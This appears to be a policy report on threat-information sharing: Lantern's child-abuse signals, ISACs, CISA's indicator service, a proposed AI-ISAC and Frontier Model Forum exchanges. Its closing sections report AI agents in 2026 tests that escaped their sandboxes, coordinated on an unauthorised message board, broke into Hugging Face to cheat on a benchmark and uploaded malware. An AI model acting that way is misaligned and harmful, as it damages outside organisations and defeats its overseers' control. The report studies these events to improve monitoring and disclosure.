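The Tech Coalition does not publish the usual delay between upload and action. In 2026 it plans to collect outcomes throughout the year instead of relying on an annual survey, and to count signals that matched activity the recipient had already dealt with. That count would give outsiders a rough idea of how often Lantern's information comes too late.

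### How Block found 18 accounts

One of the clearest examples of usable information began with a law enforcement request to Meta. Investigators were looking into a man who was producing and distributing CSAM and coordinating abuse, apparently for money. Meta found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. The people involved seemed to include a mother and a babysitter with direct access to children.

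Meta reported the case to NCMEC and uploaded signals to Lantern, along with the context. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to identify 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM. It closed the accounts, banned the users and reported the activity to the authorities. Microsoft found several Xbox accounts linked to the case and acted against those too.

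A payment for abuse material can look exactly like a payment for a second-hand bicycle, and Block would not normally see the conversation that preceded it. Meta could see the conversation but not who else had paid. The Tech Coalition concluded that Block would have struggled to connect the payments to child abuse without Meta's information. The coalition has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is convincing.

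The arrests are harder to credit to Lantern. Law enforcement confirmed that Meta's information contributed to a multi-agency investigation and several arrests, but Meta had also reported the case to NCMEC, and police were investigating before Meta uploaded anything. Lantern's own contribution was the action against the Cash App and Xbox accounts. The published description has no dates, so it does not show whether Block found the accounts within hours or months.

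### What banks and payment firms add

Payment firms can trace payments after a conversation has moved where a social network can't monitor it, and they can close the accounts that make sextortion profitable. Western Union told the Tech Coalition that it found Lantern's sextortion leads particularly useful because it received very few such leads from law enforcement.

From August 2024 to mid-2025, the Tech Coalition tested passing signals from Meta, MEGA and Snap to Block's Cash App, PayPal and Western Union. The Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* reports 1,935 signals and 108 investigations, or about one investigation for every 18 signals. Several signals may concern the same suspect, so the share of useful signals could be higher than this ratio suggests.

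The pilot had tighter rules than the rest of Lantern. Payment firms used a separate database, and technology companies could share a signal only after confirming that the case had a financial component. Signals linked to a transaction with a known date and amount worked best. Even so, the firms did not always get enough context to investigate properly.

Payment firms also cannot upload signals about suspects to Lantern, only receive them. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* shows that this restriction has outlasted the pilot. If Block discovers that a banned seller has dozens of other customers, it can report those customers to the authorities but cannot use Lantern to alert the social networks where they may be looking for children. The restriction protects financial privacy but blocks some of the most valuable leads. The Tech Coalition has announced that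 Lantern will expand to financial institutions worldwide, so the restriction will affect more firms.

Exchanges that deal with scams rely more on banks as sources. Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange lets banks send Meta information about scams, so leads can go from banks to a platform, which Lantern doesn't allow. The Global Signal Exchange is a clearing house for scam signals from several industries. *Confronting scams at scale* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), written by its co-founders, cites an estimate by Nasdaq Verafin, a company that fights financial crime, that scams cost victims $62 billion in 2025.

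Speed matters even more for scams than for most Lantern cases. Block can usefully close a CSAM seller's account weeks after a sale, but a bank may have only minutes to stop a scam victim's transfer. A scam exchange should therefore publish how long it takes to remove a scammer's account or advertisement after a bank's first report.

### AI-related signals

Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-related CSAM and similar content through Lantern in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All the 2025 signals were links shared by social media companies. The most common type led to "nudify" services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Some of these services are websites, and others are apps available through major app stores.

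These links could partly make up for the weakness of hash matching against generated images. A single link to a nudify service lets a social network block its advertisements or an app store remove it, however many different pictures the service produces. But the operator can move to a new address, so a link may not stay useful for long.

An AI developer would get more from prompts, the instructions users type into a model. It could test a prompt against its own safeguards or search for other users who had tried it. Lantern carries prompts, but the Tech Coalition counts them together with keywords, so it is unclear how many of the 32,729 signals in that class are prompts. Developers could contribute prompts themselves, along with details of users who repeatedly try to generate CSAM.

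For 2026, the Tech Coalition planned to bring in more AI companies and set up a group where they could work out what to share and how to use it. Lantern's website now lists OpenAI among its 35 participants. Developers have already cooperated on reports to the authorities. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, with space for the user's prompts and the model's output. A second template covers abusive images that a developer's staff accidentally produce while testing a model. These reports go to NCMEC and do not warn other developers, but a common format for prompts could make later sharing between companies easier.

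### The human rights assessment

The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR to assess Lantern before its launch. BSR identified eight groups of rights that the programme could affect, including privacy, free expression and bodily security, and made 19 recommendations.

BSR's central concern was that Lantern could spread one company's mistake to many others. Account information is the most useful information companies share through Lantern, but it is also the most likely to harm an innocent person. If a company wrongly identifies someone as an offender and shares the account, several services may close that person's accounts, and the person then has to appeal to each one separately. The risk is greatest for behaviour without a clear definition, such as grooming. BSR noted that people in some places have accused LGBTQ people of grooming for discussing sexual orientation or gender identity online.

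More context would help recipients avoid such mistakes. Some participants told BSR that signals often lacked the detail participants needed to understand or trust them. For instance, a company might hesitate to act on a sexualised image of an older teenager without evidence of the person's age. But providing more context can mean sharing more private messages, which BSR also warned about. The Tech Coalition cannot fully resolve this conflict, though sending detailed signals only to the companies concerned means fewer people see them.

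At the launch, the Tech Coalition said it had implemented nine of the recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It limits how long signals stay in the database and has since introduced two-factor authentication. When it extended Lantern to payment firms, it asked BSR for another review, because losing access to financial services can affect many other parts of a person's life.

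Participants must refuse signals from governments and disclose any government attempt to gain access. Three companies told the Tech Coalition in 2024 that they had received requests for information related to Lantern. Police requests can still lead indirectly to new signals in the database. In the Block case, a police request prompted Meta's investigation, and Meta then uploaded signals from the case.

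Lantern's rules on sharing children's information have loosened. In 2023, BSR listed a ban on sharing information about children and teenage users among Lantern's safeguards. By 2025, the Tech Coalition had a procedure for sharing information about minors who abuse others. Companies must take extra care to verify that sharing is necessary, add a special tag, and work with the Tech Coalition to limit the recipients, sending the signal directly to the company concerned. The change has a good reason, since the suspects in two of the cases published for 2025 were 13 and 17, but it also exposes children to the kind of error BSR feared.

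BSR also recommended that the Tech Coalition publish the numbers of unsubstantiated signals and wrongful account removals. The 2024 and 2025 reports contain neither figure. Participants deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, some because their retention period had ended and others because they did not meet Lantern's rules. The Tech Coalition keeps only the type of each deleted signal and the date of its removal. This protects the people whose details were in the database, but it prevents anyone from working out later how many deleted signals were mistakes.

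## Exchanging indicators of cyberattacks

Indicators of cyberattacks are easier to use than leads about people, but attackers can also replace them more easily. A bank that receives the address of a server attacking its competitors can block it automatically, while a company that receives a username through Lantern has to investigate a person before it can act.

US financial firms founded the first ISAC, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and most critical industries now have one. Health-ISAC serves hospitals, drug makers and other health organisations, while IT-ISAC serves technology companies.

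### What moves through an ISAC

Members send the centre whatever they have noticed, such as a phishing email, a malicious file or an account of a break-in. The centre's analysts compare these reports with one another and with outside sources, add context and send out alerts. The analysts can leave out the name of the member that reported an attack, which matters to a bank that does not want its customers to know it was attacked.

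Computers also exchange many indicators directly. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a common format for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the protocol that computers use to request and deliver these descriptions. A STIX indicator must contain a pattern to search for, such as an internet address, and the time from which it is valid. The sender can add an expiry date, a confidence score and links to the malware or attacker involved. Because these additions are optional, a feed can follow the standard and still contain little more than addresses.

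Senders use Traffic Light Protocol labels to show how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol and published the current version in 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people on a call |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
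| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A label that limits who may see information can also limit what a recipient can do with it. For example, suppose a small bank pays an outside company to run its firewall. If the bank receives an address marked Amber+Strict, it may have to ask the sender's permission before the company can block the address.

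Members also talk to one another during an attack. In September 2012, attackers began flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic. They struck Bank of America on 18 September and JPMorgan Chase the next day. FS-ISAC raised its threat level for the sector to "high" that day. Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC came under attack the following week. Those three banks had several days to prepare, though their customers still had trouble reaching the websites.

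Health-ISAC also sends alerts to individual organisations whose vulnerable equipment it has found exposed to the internet. These alerts are highly usable because the recipient doesn't have to search its own systems for a match. IT-ISAC members discuss threats in a technical committee and special interest groups, according to IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

### One address, from one bank to another

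The following example is invented, but the steps are typical.

1. An employee at Bank A opens an email attachment, and security software raises an alarm. An analyst runs the file on an isolated computer and sees it contact a server at 203.0.113.7.
2. The analyst checks that no legitimate websites share this address, removes the employee's name, labels the report Amber and sends it to the ISAC.
3. An analyst at the ISAC finds that two other members have reported the same malware. The ISAC publishes a STIX indicator with a high confidence score and an expiry date two weeks away.
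4. Bank B's software asks the ISAC's TAXII server for new indicators every hour. It downloads this one and checks it against the bank's own rules, which allow automatic blocking only above a certain confidence score.
5. Bank B's firewall blocks the address. The software also searches the past month's logs and finds a computer that contacted the server last Tuesday.

The log search may be the most valuable result, because it shows Bank B that an attacker may already be inside its network, while the block only prevents future contact.

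Most of the delay comes from the three steps that need an analyst. Bank B's software adds an hour at most. The banks could save time by skipping the checks, but if the address belonged to a hosting company, Bank B might block thousands of harmless websites. Bank B can also report back a match using a standard STIX record called a sighting.

The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes a similar procedure at the US Treasury. The Treasury's security centre logs each incoming indicator and scans the department's network for matching events. If analysts find a threat not yet known outside Treasury, they write an "Early Warning Indicator", which the centre's leadership must approve before other agencies receive it. A separate Treasury office writes unclassified versions of intelligence about threats to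 banks, and Treasury's intelligence staff verify them before they go to the financial sector.

### Why an address expires before a method

Attackers can rent a new server in minutes, and often do once defenders block the old one. The hosting company may then give the old address to an innocent customer, whom defenders will block if the address stays on a blocklist too long. File hashes can expire even faster, because most malware indicators use cryptographic hashes, which change when even one byte of the file changes.

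Attackers' methods are harder to replace than their files or addresses. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how hard they are for attackers to replace, with file hashes at the bottom, addresses just above them and attackers' behaviour at the top. For example, a group might break into companies by phoning the help desk, pretending to be an employee and asking for a password reset. Its phone numbers and servers may change every week, but a company that calls employees back on a known number before resetting a password is protected against the whole group and others who use the same trick.

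However, someone has to read a description of a method, work out whether the company is exposed and change a procedure or write a detection rule, because the company can't load the description into a firewall. That can take weeks, but the protection may last for years. An ISAC therefore needs both its feed and its analysts.

AI may make indicators go out of date even faster. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that favours decentralised approaches to security, reported that advanced models can now discover a flaw and write working attack code for it at the same time. If attackers can also produce new malware and move to new servers more cheaply, defenders will have less time to use each hash or address.

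### How little threat feeds overlap

Many companies also get indicators from free public lists or buy them from security vendors. Researchers have found that these lists largely differ, which suggests that the sources detect different attacks and that pooling their lists would add substantial coverage.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, some public and some commercial. Few entries appeared in more than one feed, even when the feeds claimed to cover the same type of threat. The feeds listed only a small fraction of the computers that a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses, had recorded scanning the internet for targets. Some feeds also contained addresses that could not have been attacking anyone or that belonged to popular legitimate services.

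Paid feeds did not agree much better. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared indicators from two leading vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Some of this could have been because the vendors followed different attackers, so the paper also compared their indicators for 22 groups that both claimed to track. The average overlap was still only 2.5 to 4.0 percent. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average, by which time an attacker may well have stopped using it.

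Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between samples, and the same method can estimate how many indicators a group has. If two vendors independently find n₁ and n₂ of the group's indicators and have m in common, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. For example, if each vendor lists 1,000 indicators and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30, or about 33,000. The combined list has 1,970 entries, which is nearly twice as many as either vendor's but only about 6 percent of the estimated total.

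The estimate is rough because vendors do not sample attackers at random. If one vendor has mostly European customers and the other mostly Asian ones, their data will overlap less than chance would predict, and the estimate will be too high. If both copy from the same public reports, it will be too low. Some of the mismatch may come from errors or disagreement about which group was behind an attack.

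Low overlap between feeds is a good reason to pool them, since each new contributor brings mostly new information. Some security vendors already pool indicators through the Cyber Threat Alliance, which requires its members to contribute. But with low overlap, even a large pool may miss most attacks, so a company cannot assume an address is safe just because no feed lists it. Quality is also harder to check, because recipients can rarely confirm an entry by finding it in a second feed.

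An indicator's usefulness to an ISAC depends more on how often attackers reuse the same servers or methods against several members than on how new the indicator is to the pool. If an attacker uses a new server for each bank, the server address Bank A shares will never match anything at Bank B. Firms in the same sector are more likely to face the same attackers than a random group of companies, which is a reason to organise sharing by sector.

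Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. The professionals worried less about coverage than about analysts' time, and they preferred a small amount of selected, well-explained information. The sample is small, but this preference may help explain why the US government's exchange lost participants while it carried millions of indicators.

### The rise and fall of the government's exchange

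CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. It provides the automated part of an ISAC's service free to companies, public bodies and foreign partners in any sector. The DHS Office of Inspector General describes three collections of indicators: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for non-federal organisations that sign a further agreement. CISA cannot reveal a private contributor's identity to other agencies without the contributor's consent. This protects companies but can make it hard for agencies to ask follow-up questions.

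| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants in CISA's threat-sharing service fell by 56 percent and the number of indicators by 93 percent. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspector general blamed poor outreach, while CISA partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing.

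The drops in participants and in indicators were largely separate events. About half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18 percent, so most of them had probably contributed little. The number of indicators collapsed the following year, when only 15 more participants left. One federal partner, which had supplied about nine million indicators, accounted for almost the entire drop. It had unspecified security concerns about transferring data from its system into AIS.

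Better outreach might have kept more of the smaller participants, but it would not have prevented the collapse in volume. According to The Record, CISA reported spending $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 on information sharing but had no detailed account of how it used the money.

The recovery in 2024 depended just as much on one contributor, the company that joined that March. This company, a cybersecurity platform that passes on data from its customers, added more than four million indicators to each of the federal and public collections. If these were mostly the same indicators, the total of 10.3 million counts many of them twice.

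The participant numbers may understate how many organisations AIS reaches. CyberScoop points out that some participants are ISACs that may have hundreds of members. But the Intelligence Community OIG found that two of the main federal agencies, Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, did not use AIS to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024. Agencies also shared information by email, in written reports and in person, and the inspectors concluded that sharing across the government had improved.

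The Internet Governance Project regards AIS as proof that central government exchanges don't work. The evidence for this programme is poor, but it doesn't show that all central exchanges must fail. An ISAC is also a central exchange, but its analysts know the sector and can add the context that AIS users said was missing.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. In September 2025, CISA told the inspectors that it had no near-term plan to close the programme and expected to finish weighing its costs and benefits by the end of June 2026. If AIS continues, CISA plans to build it into a newer platform that also connects to commercial feeds. A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share indicators, but it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

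### Whether AI needs its own ISAC

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, to be set up by the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

By early December 2026, the government had not announced that the AI-ISAC was open. The most recent detailed official account appears to be from 3 February, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, spoke to reporters. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and that he did not know of a timeline. In August, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the Action Plan's 103 recommendations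 and found no publicly verifiable progress on 33 of them. Its discussion of the results does not mention the AI-ISAC.

An executive order in June 2026 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). AI developers and operators of essential services are supposed to tell one another about flaws they have found and avoid searching the same software twice (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities.

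The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law thinks the Gold Eagle clearinghouse mirrors the AI-ISAC proposal. The two overlap, but Gold Eagle deals with weaknesses in software rather than traces of attacks. It could tell a hospital which software to patch first. An AI-ISAC could also warn the hospital that a criminal group was using a chatbot to write phishing emails to its staff. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch.

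Some commentators also objected to putting Treasury in charge because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among its core areas of expertise, according to Mondaq. Treasury has not recently used AIS to receive indicators, which weakens the case for choosing it, though it has experience sharing threat information with banks.

Responsibility has since become even less clear. In October, President Trump announced an AI task force to coordinate the government's work with AI firms and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) observed in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the agency that had been developing the AI-ISAC, was absent from the project. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies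 on a Reuters story, describes a discussion of possible approaches but no new rule.

IT-ISAC argues that the government should use the existing centres. It points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI-related threats, and ISACs in different sectors exchange information through a national council. The government can already share any intelligence it has about these threats. Six months before the Action Plan, CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI security information (CISA, 2025).

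IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a rival, but its argument against a new centre is strong where AI only makes a familiar attack faster or cheaper. A bank blocks a malicious server the same way whether a person or a model wrote the malware. A new centre would also need time to earn members' trust, and companies that belong to several centres would have to send the same report more than once.

The argument for relying on industry ISACs is weaker for information that only AI developers have. A developer may see a user planning attacks on a hospital, a bank and a power company before any of them notices. Each victim's ISAC would learn only about the attack on its own industry, and only after it began. Attacks on the models themselves are also hard to assign to a single industry, because companies in every industry now use the same few models.

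Supporters of a new body also want it to handle secrets that ordinary ISACs cannot. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and developers would combine what they know. She points out that intelligence on how hostile groups seek dangerous capabilities is highly classified, and that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological misuse. The existing clearance system would reach few people in the private sector, where CISA counted only 1,991 active clearances in 2024, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. But Hersman's proposal goes well beyond exchanging indicators, so it does not show that the AI-ISAC is the right body to handle these secrets.

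Companies are making their own plans without waiting for the government to decide. Andersen had said in February that he wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August the Open Secure AI Alliance, led by the chip maker NVIDIA, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Existing centres are moving into the area too. In September, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced an AI defence pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments.

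Food and farming companies shared threat information through a special interest group at IT-ISAC for about a decade before they launched their own ISAC in 2023. As a compromise, AI developers could start the same way, using IT-ISAC's analysts and links to other sectors, and set up a separate centre later if they needed one.

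## Exchange among frontier AI developers

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have a private channel for warning one another about dangers specific to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The channel operates under a voluntary agreement that all six signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 as an industry-supported non-profit, and Amazon and Meta have since joined.

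### What the agreement covers

The Forum and its members' lawyers and technical experts spent about a year settling the scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods, along with technical indicators.
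- *Capabilities of concern* are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

These categories leave out a lot of everyday misuse. If a developer closes a fraudster's account for using its chatbot to write phishing emails, the agreement may give it no way to warn rivals that he will probably try one of them next. He has not attacked the model, so he does not fit the Forum's definition of a threat, and writing emails is unlikely to count as a capability of concern. Companies use Lantern to share this kind of lead about child abuse. The Forum deliberately kept its scope narrow to concentrate on serious dangers that existing channels do not handle well.

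The agreement also restricts how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, building safeguards, conducting safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

This closed list matters most for capabilities of concern. A developer that tells its rivals that an unreleased model has become much better at biology also reveals a commercial secret. Under the list, rivals may use the warning to design safety tests for their own models but not to plan a competing product.

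The nine uses do not include warning an outsider. A developer that learned from a rival about a coming attack on a hospital might therefore need the rival's permission before alerting the hospital. The full agreement may address this, but the Forum's summary does not.

### What the Forum has published about results

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used the channel to prepare guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate user or a dangerous one. For example, a nurse or someone planning an attack might ask how a virus spreads. In May, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

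Neither update describes any of these improvements in enough detail for an outsider to check it. The updates also omit how many items members shared, how long the items took to arrive and which companies contributed.

| Question | Answer from the Forum's publications |
|---|---|
| Does a specific item move? | Yes. Members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks |
| Can the recipient match it? | Probably. A developer can run a jailbreak against its own model, but the Forum gives no results |
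| Does it arrive in time? | Unknown |
| May the recipient act on it? | Yes, within the nine permitted uses |
| Does the result come back? | Unknown. The Forum has heard of improvements but does not say whether the senders have |

The Forum has reasons to withhold information, so the unknowns do not mean that the exchange is slow or one-sided. It has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, since people could use published ones before every developer had fixed them. With only six members, it also has a reason not to name contributors, since a company that reported many flaws in its own model might look careless when it was only being thorough.

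But these reasons do not apply to totals or to how long fixes take. Lantern handles material that is at least as sensitive, and the Tech Coalition still publishes yearly counts for each type of signal. The Forum could publish the number of vulnerabilities members shared, the number that also affected a second company's model, and that company's median time to fix them. These figures would probably not help an attacker.

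The volume may be low by design. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that channels for frontier AI risks should favour meaningful information over volume. He presumably wants the Forum's own channel to work this way. If so, a low total would not by itself be a sign of failure, but outsiders would need to see outcomes to judge the channel. The Forum promised in May to publish more lessons over the coming months.

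The channel also leaves out some important companies, such as xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, which are not Forum members. The Forum plans a pilot that would let other frontier developers take part without joining.

### Cross-testing and briefings

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results that August. Cross-testing avoids the matching problem because every finding concerns the recipient's own model. It can also find weaknesses that a company's staff never thought to test for. However, the models were already public, so any flaws had reached users before the tests. The exercise also involved only two companies and a single round of tests.

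Developers have also briefed one another about their published research. Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum helped Anthropic notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreak vulnerabilities that Anthropic published. It also helped OpenAI notify them about its threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse OpenAI's models.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "responsible notification" but does not say whether the researchers were briefed before or after publication. An early briefing could give a rival time to fix the same flaw, while a later one would add little to the public report. The Forum also says the briefings covered "key lessons", so they may not have included account names or other details that a recipient could search for.

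### Sharing evidence of model copying

Developers have a stronger commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can send millions of questions to another company's model and train on the answers. US developers call this adversarial distillation when it breaches their terms of service.

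Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The article relied on people familiar with the matter and does not establish what the companies sent one another or how quickly.

Sharing should help here because the copiers used more than one provider. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from US models. According to the agencies, the companies divided the work among several providers so that none would see the whole campaign. If OpenAI and Anthropic each saw only a moderately suspicious customer, comparing payment details or request patterns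 might show that both were dealing with the same one.

The dates do not show that developers protect their commercial assets faster than they protect the public. The agencies traced the copying back to at least late 2024, more than a year before the reported cooperation. By the time of that cooperation, the agreement that covers jailbreaks and weapons-related capabilities was also about a year old. In June, Meserole was still asking for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share, and he said it would be especially valuable for distillation. That suggests legal doubts were holding back the commercial exchange too.

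Copying is also partly a public safety problem. As Meserole pointed out, a student model can acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the student if its maker releases it openly. This argument is sound, although the companies have an interest in making it.

A bigger difference may be whether a developer is sharing evidence of someone else's wrongdoing or of its own mistakes. A developer that reports copying is the victim, but one that reports that its own model broke into another company's computers risks lawsuits and bad publicity.

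### How developers learned of the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. It ran the models as agents that could use software and carry out many steps on their own. The agents had no authorised access to the internet, but they found flaws in Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, and used them to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

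*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In the timeline below, the dates for OpenAI come from its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later Anthropic assessment.

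| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet | Staff inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI | Staff inside OpenAI |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing | OpenAI and Artifactory's maker, JFrog |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | The public |
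| 20 July | OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents | Staff inside OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and published a statement | Hugging Face and the public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its own test records and found three break-ins | Staff inside Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic sent out notices | Its testing partner, Irregular, and two of the three affected organisations |
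| 30 July | Anthropic published its findings | The public |
| 9 September | Anthropic published a fourth case, from January | The public |

Anthropic wrote that it began its review in response to OpenAI's public disclosure, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation. This is the best evidence on how one developer learned of another's incident, and it suggests that Anthropic learned from a public statement. There is less evidence on how OpenAI learned of Anthropic's cases. The earliest documented opportunity was Anthropic's post on 30 July, but no published account gives the date OpenAI learned of them.

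The companies may still have exchanged private warnings. Each described whom it had notified, and neither mentioned another AI developer, but a company might leave a confidential call to a rival out of a public post. OpenAI (2026) listed Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software and the owners of other services its agents had used. Anthropic also told PyPI, a public registry of software packages, because one of its models had uploaded malware there. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation process, so their work cannot settle the matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists its latest update as 12 May, before any of these disclosures.

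The agreement would have covered a private warning, because its capabilities of concern include cyberattacks and model autonomy. The events that led OpenAI to open a security incident on 5 July were also the kind of near-miss that the Forum wants companies to share voluntarily, since agents had escaped their restrictions but had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

### How useful the public disclosure was

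OpenAI's statement on 21 July was usable information even though it was published on a blog. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three break-ins by the following day. None of the affected organisations it reached had noticed anything. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published its results and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

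The match was less direct than with a hash. OpenAI's models had broken out through an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had an open path to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the test setup. The models' instructions also wrongly described the environment as a simulation. A detector built for the flaw in OpenAI's case would have missed Anthropic's cases, so the general warning that models might be reaching the internet during tests was more useful.

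A private warning from OpenAI could have started Anthropic's review 18 days earlier if sent on 5 July, or about eight weeks earlier if sent in late May. But OpenAI could not have sent a clear warning at either time, because the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Better sharing between companies would not have solved OpenAI's failure to pass information along internally.

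Anthropic's delays also came mainly before it had anything to share. The earliest of its first three cases dated from April, but the company did not find them until July. Its first search missed a set of records that contained the fourth case. Anthropic found these records in August while preparing material for METR, when the case was about seven months old. By comparison, it had taken two days to act on OpenAI's disclosure.

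Public disclosure also has limits that a confidential channel could overcome. Three days after OpenAI's statement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI did not publish its full account until 26 August, more than five weeks after its first statement. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company shared updates with the wider community through a blog and a talk at Black Hat, a security conference.

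Even the August reports omitted material that other developers could use to check whether their monitoring tools would catch similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 excerpts to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. The Forum's agreement exists partly to let members exchange this kind of sensitive information safely.

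Some of the later findings were immediately useful. OpenAI concluded that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not been running the system on these tests. Another developer could check in an afternoon whether its own monitoring covers such tests. If OpenAI reached its conclusion well before 26 August, it could have told its rivals sooner.

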